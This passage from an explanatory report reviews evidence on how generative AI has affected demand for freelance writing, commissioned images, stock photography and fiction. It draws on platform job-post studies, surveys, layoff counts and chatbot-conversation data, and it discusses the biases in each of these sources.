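| Monthly earnings per freelancer (Hui and colleagues) | −5.2% | −5.2% |

The 2 percent estimate of the fall in jobs is probably too low. In the same analysis, writers' chance of starting any job in a given month fell by about a tenth, and those who did find work started 4.7 percent fewer jobs. Together, these imply a fall of about 14 percent (0.9 × 0.953 ≈ 0.86). The estimates differ probably because Hui and colleagues transformed the job counts with a function that behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but not near zero. Only about 12 percent of the writers started a job in a typical month, so most of the counts were zero. The earnings estimate may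 be too low for the same reason.

The study also didn't cover anyone who had given up and closed their account by April 2023, or work that freelancers found elsewhere.

#### Pay and experience

The published version of the job-post study, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), reports that freelancers faced more competition for the remaining writing and coding jobs, which were more complex and better paid. But average pay per job can rise even when freelancers earn less in total. For example, if clients post ten jobs at $20 and ten at $200, the average is $110. If AI then does eight of the $20 jobs, the average rises to $170, but clients' total spending falls from $2,200 to $2,040.

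A good record didn't protect freelancers in Hui and colleagues' study. The most successful may even have lost more work than the others, in both writing and images. One possible reason is that they charged more and didn't cut their prices when a cheap substitute appeared. Another is that weaker freelancers adopted AI faster and caught up.

In *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, the Oxford researcher Fabian Stephany (2026) is more optimistic about skilled freelancers. He writes that AI has hit translation, basic copywriting and simple graphic design hardest, while Upwork reports growth in contracts worth more than $1,000. The two accounts are compatible, because a successful freelancer may have earned a good living from simple jobs. Complicated assignments seem to offer some protection, but freelancers with impressive profiles don't necessarily get them.

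### Why the evidence for pictures is weaker

The 18 percent fall in graphic design posts depends on how one calculates the average. Demirci and colleagues gave each of 61 countries equal weight. Graphic design's share of all posts, however, rose from 22.2 to 24.3 percent after the image generators came out. That is an increase of about 10 percent, compared with 11 percent for the comparison jobs, so graphic design lost almost nothing relative to them. Writing did badly by both measures, and its share of all posts fell from 10.0 to 7.9 percent after ChatGPT's release.

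Other early studies also disagree about image work. Jing Liu and colleagues analysed jobs, bids and payments and found less demand for writing and coding but no such effect for image work, according to *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026). *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) mentions that on a platform where designers compete for commissions, weaker designers left after image generators arrived, while stronger ones moved to more complex projects.

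*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) found that established artists in a market for commissioned art received 116 percent more orders and earned 65 percent more revenue after generative AI arrived. Their revenue per order therefore fell by about a quarter (1.65 / 2.16 ≈ 0.76). The study suggests that clients still needed artists because the AI of the time couldn't make small changes to a picture. Newer image models can, though they often alter other details as well, so this advantage has probably weakened.

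Freelancers' accounts are more pessimistic. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, including 11 in design and media. Ten of those 11 used AI tools, and seven said that AI was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for freelancers. One designer said that a logo that used to take three to five days took at most 15 minutes with AI. Thirty interviews are too few to measure how much work has disappeared, but they show that some freelancers who use AI still feel threatened by it.

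### What later studies add

Teutloff and colleagues show which writing jobs disappeared. They sorted more than 3 million job posts into 116 groups by the skills that clients requested, then judged whether a language model could replace the freelancers in each group, help them or do neither. The paper came out in 2025, but its data end in September 2023.

Posts for replaceable skills fell by 7 percent, and by 25 percent relative to posts for unaffected skills. Most of the relative decline came from growth in posts for other skills on the platform. The largest declines were in short, standard texts, at 59 percent for "About Us" pages and 52 percent for property descriptions. The declines were concentrated in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for people to build AI chatbots nearly tripled, but few copywriters could easily switch to that work.

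*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest figures. Content-writing posts on Upwork fell at more than twice the overall rate between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025. The table shows how each category's share of posts changed over the following year.

| Category | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Relative change |
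|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Professional and business writing | 0.51% | 0.41% | −20% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |

A category can lose share just because another grows. Mobile app development gained 2.27 percentage points over the same year, which would be enough to explain the small loss in graphic design but not the 31 percent loss in content writing. This suggests that writing work was still declining more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Illustration falls between graphic design and content writing.

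Chin and colleagues also compared these posts with a sample of more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations. Content writing made up 14.5 percent of the conversations and art and illustration 5.9 percent, far more than their shares of Upwork posts. Some of those users would once have hired a freelancer, but many would never have paid anyone for a birthday poem or a picture of their dog. The comparison can't separate the two groups, and the researchers call their evidence descriptive. They work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if people believe that AI is reorganising freelance work rather than destroying it.

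### Stock images and the flood of uploads

Stock libraries license ready-made pictures to publishers, advertisers and website owners. By April 2025, AI had generated half of the photos on Adobe Stock, or more than 300 million, according to a figure that Klinge and colleagues cite.

That number measures what is in the catalogue, not what customers bought. At the $0.001 per picture that Appenzeller paid in 2022, generating 300 million pictures would cost about $300,000. A contributor can upload thousands of generated pictures that nobody licenses, and each one still raises the machine-made share. Klinge and colleagues warn against confusing the rate at which people create such work with its appeal.

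Machine-made pictures can hurt photographers even when they don't sell, because they crowd the search results. If a buyer looks at the first hundred pictures and half are machine-made, human work has only half the places it used to have. To measure the harm, researchers would need licence sales for human and machine-made pictures, along with contributors' earnings before and after the influx, because neither can be worked out from the catalogue's size.

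It also doesn't show whether human contributors have left. The closest evidence comes from sites where artists display their work. *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (2024) examined uploads to ArtStation and DeviantArt by 250 artists with more than 2,000 followers. Senior artists were uploading less and junior artists more. The paper suggests that senior artists feared others would copy their work, and junior artists were using AI to make pictures faster. It doesn't firmly test either explanation. An artist who stops posting pictures online may also be selling as many as before.

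### What surveys and job figures can show

Surveys can reach people who don't use freelance platforms. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) surveyed illustrators, designers, painters and other professionals. Most strongly disliked generative AI and chose not to use it. Some still had to work with it because clients sent them AI-generated pictures as a starting point. These jobs still count as commissions, even though the client has already done part of the inventive work with AI. The survey covered working practices, so it doesn't show how much income artists have lost.

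Income surveys by authors' and artists' societies have a problem with self-selection, because members who have lost work have more reason to reply. Suppose that 10 percent of a society's members have lost work to AI and that they are three times as likely as the others to answer. They will then make up 25 percent of the replies:

0.10 × 3 / (0.10 × 3 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.25

The survey can also be biased in the opposite direction, because people who give up writing or illustration often leave the society and never receive the questionnaire. Asking the same people about their income every year, including those who have left, would avoid much of this bias. Most novelists' earnings also vary greatly from year to year because advances arrive irregularly, so a single bad year is weak evidence of AI's effect on their income.

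Employment figures don't depend on who chooses to answer a society's survey, but they are too broad to show what has happened to illustrators or novelists. In December 2026, Goldman Sachs reported that AI was holding back employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). An earlier Goldman analysis found that job growth in graphic design and marketing consulting was below its pre-AI trend (eWeek, *Goldman Sachs*).

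Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month across the whole economy. The October figure was only about 1,200. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It also leaves out freelancers who lose work, such as an illustrator whom a magazine stops commissioning, because they were never employees. As of June, Goldman estimated with its own model that industries affected by AI were losing a net total of about 11,000 jobs a month.

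The count can also be too high, since a company that blames AI for layoffs may have been planning to cut costs anyway. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) warns against attributing all the layoffs to automation. Goldman's August report called the effects "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". Graphic design appears to be one of those industries, even though its share of Upwork posts has barely changed. Both findings could be true, because employers may be hiring fewer designers while the mix of freelance work stays the same.

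### People who generate their own stories

Readers might generate their own stories instead of buying books, so fiction could lose buyers in a way that pictures for clients can't. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found that 34 percent of 573,453 English-language chatbot conversations involved generating fiction, including role-play and scripts as well as ordinary stories.

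The conversations came from two free chatbots, running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that the Allen Institute for AI hosted on the website Hugging Face from April 2023 to May 2024. Users did not need an account but had to agree to let the researchers publish what they typed. An OpenAI model identified the requests for fiction. The researchers checked 300 conversations by hand and found that 97 percent of those the model labelled as fiction were labelled correctly, and that it missed 6 percent of the requests for fiction.

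The classification was reliable, but the users weren't typical. Hugging Face attracts people who work with AI, and a free chatbot without a login may appeal to people who want to avoid fees or request forbidden material. Among those who used the chatbot for fiction, 2 percent accounted for more than 80 percent of the fiction conversations. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell from 34 to 7.1 percent. The lower figure better reflects how common it was for the site's roughly 10,000 users to use the chatbot for fiction.

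Among the most active 2 percent of users, 69 percent of prompts repeated or closely resembled earlier ones. One user started a scene about characters from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!* thousands of times over several months, each time getting a slightly different continuation. Another requested dozens of versions of a time-travel romance, changing details such as whether a scarf was magical.

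Fiction generated with chatbots probably didn't replace many book purchases. About half of it was fan fiction, which readers can usually find online for free, and more than a quarter was sexually explicit. The chatbots' replies averaged 385 words, too short to be a good substitute for a novel. Chatbots can also write many versions of the same scene, which publishers don't sell. But people who spend every evening generating stories have less time to read books, and newer models can write much longer stories.

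Gupta and colleagues say they can only speculate about the effect on publishing. Measuring it would require comparing the same people's book purchases before and after they began generating fiction. One case they describe shows why the effect isn't obvious. A fan fiction writer discovered that a devoted reader had been putting each chapter into ChatGPT to get a version of the next one while waiting for the real one. The generated chapters didn't replace the writer's, but the writer was still hurt by what the reader had done.

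### How the markets compare

The evidence of replacement is strongest for commissioned commercial writing, especially short texts with a standard form. Studies that counted job posts and studies that followed freelancers both found losses, and the decline has continued in the newest platform data. The evidence is moderate for commissioned pictures. Simple work such as logos seems vulnerable, but researchers disagree about the size of the loss, and demand for video and animation has grown.

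For genre fiction the evidence is weak. Coral Hart's hundreds of AI-written romances show that one person can now produce a great many books, but the only account of their sales is her own. Gupta and colleagues cite research by the economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, who found that language models are causing a large influx of self-published books, many with few ratings on Amazon. As with stock pictures, the number of new titles doesn't show how many copies sell.

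Genre writers still have more reason to worry than literary novelists. Chiang thinks small choices of wording matter as much as large ones, but the chatbot users often chose the characters and their relationships and had the chatbot write the sentences. Gupta and colleagues suggest that these large choices may be all that some fan fiction readers care about. If many romance readers feel the same, a cheap machine-written series could take sales from one written by a person.

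There is no direct evidence that writers of literary fiction have lost sales to AI imitations. Training a model to imitate an author and generating a novel's worth of text cost a median of $81, but the low cost doesn't show that anyone bought the result instead of the author's next book. Researchers could test for lost sales by comparing the sales of authors whose imitators publish on Amazon with those of similar authors who have no imitators there.

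The evidence on gallery art has the same gap. A collector paid about a million dollars for a portrait by the robot Ai-Da, but the sale does not show that the collector would otherwise have bought a person's work.

Novelists and painters could lose income even if none of their buyers switch to machine-made work. Many have always supported themselves with other work, such as copywriting, translation or commercial illustration, and clients have stopped commissioning some of it. A novelist who can no longer sell product descriptions may have to take a full-time job and write fewer books.
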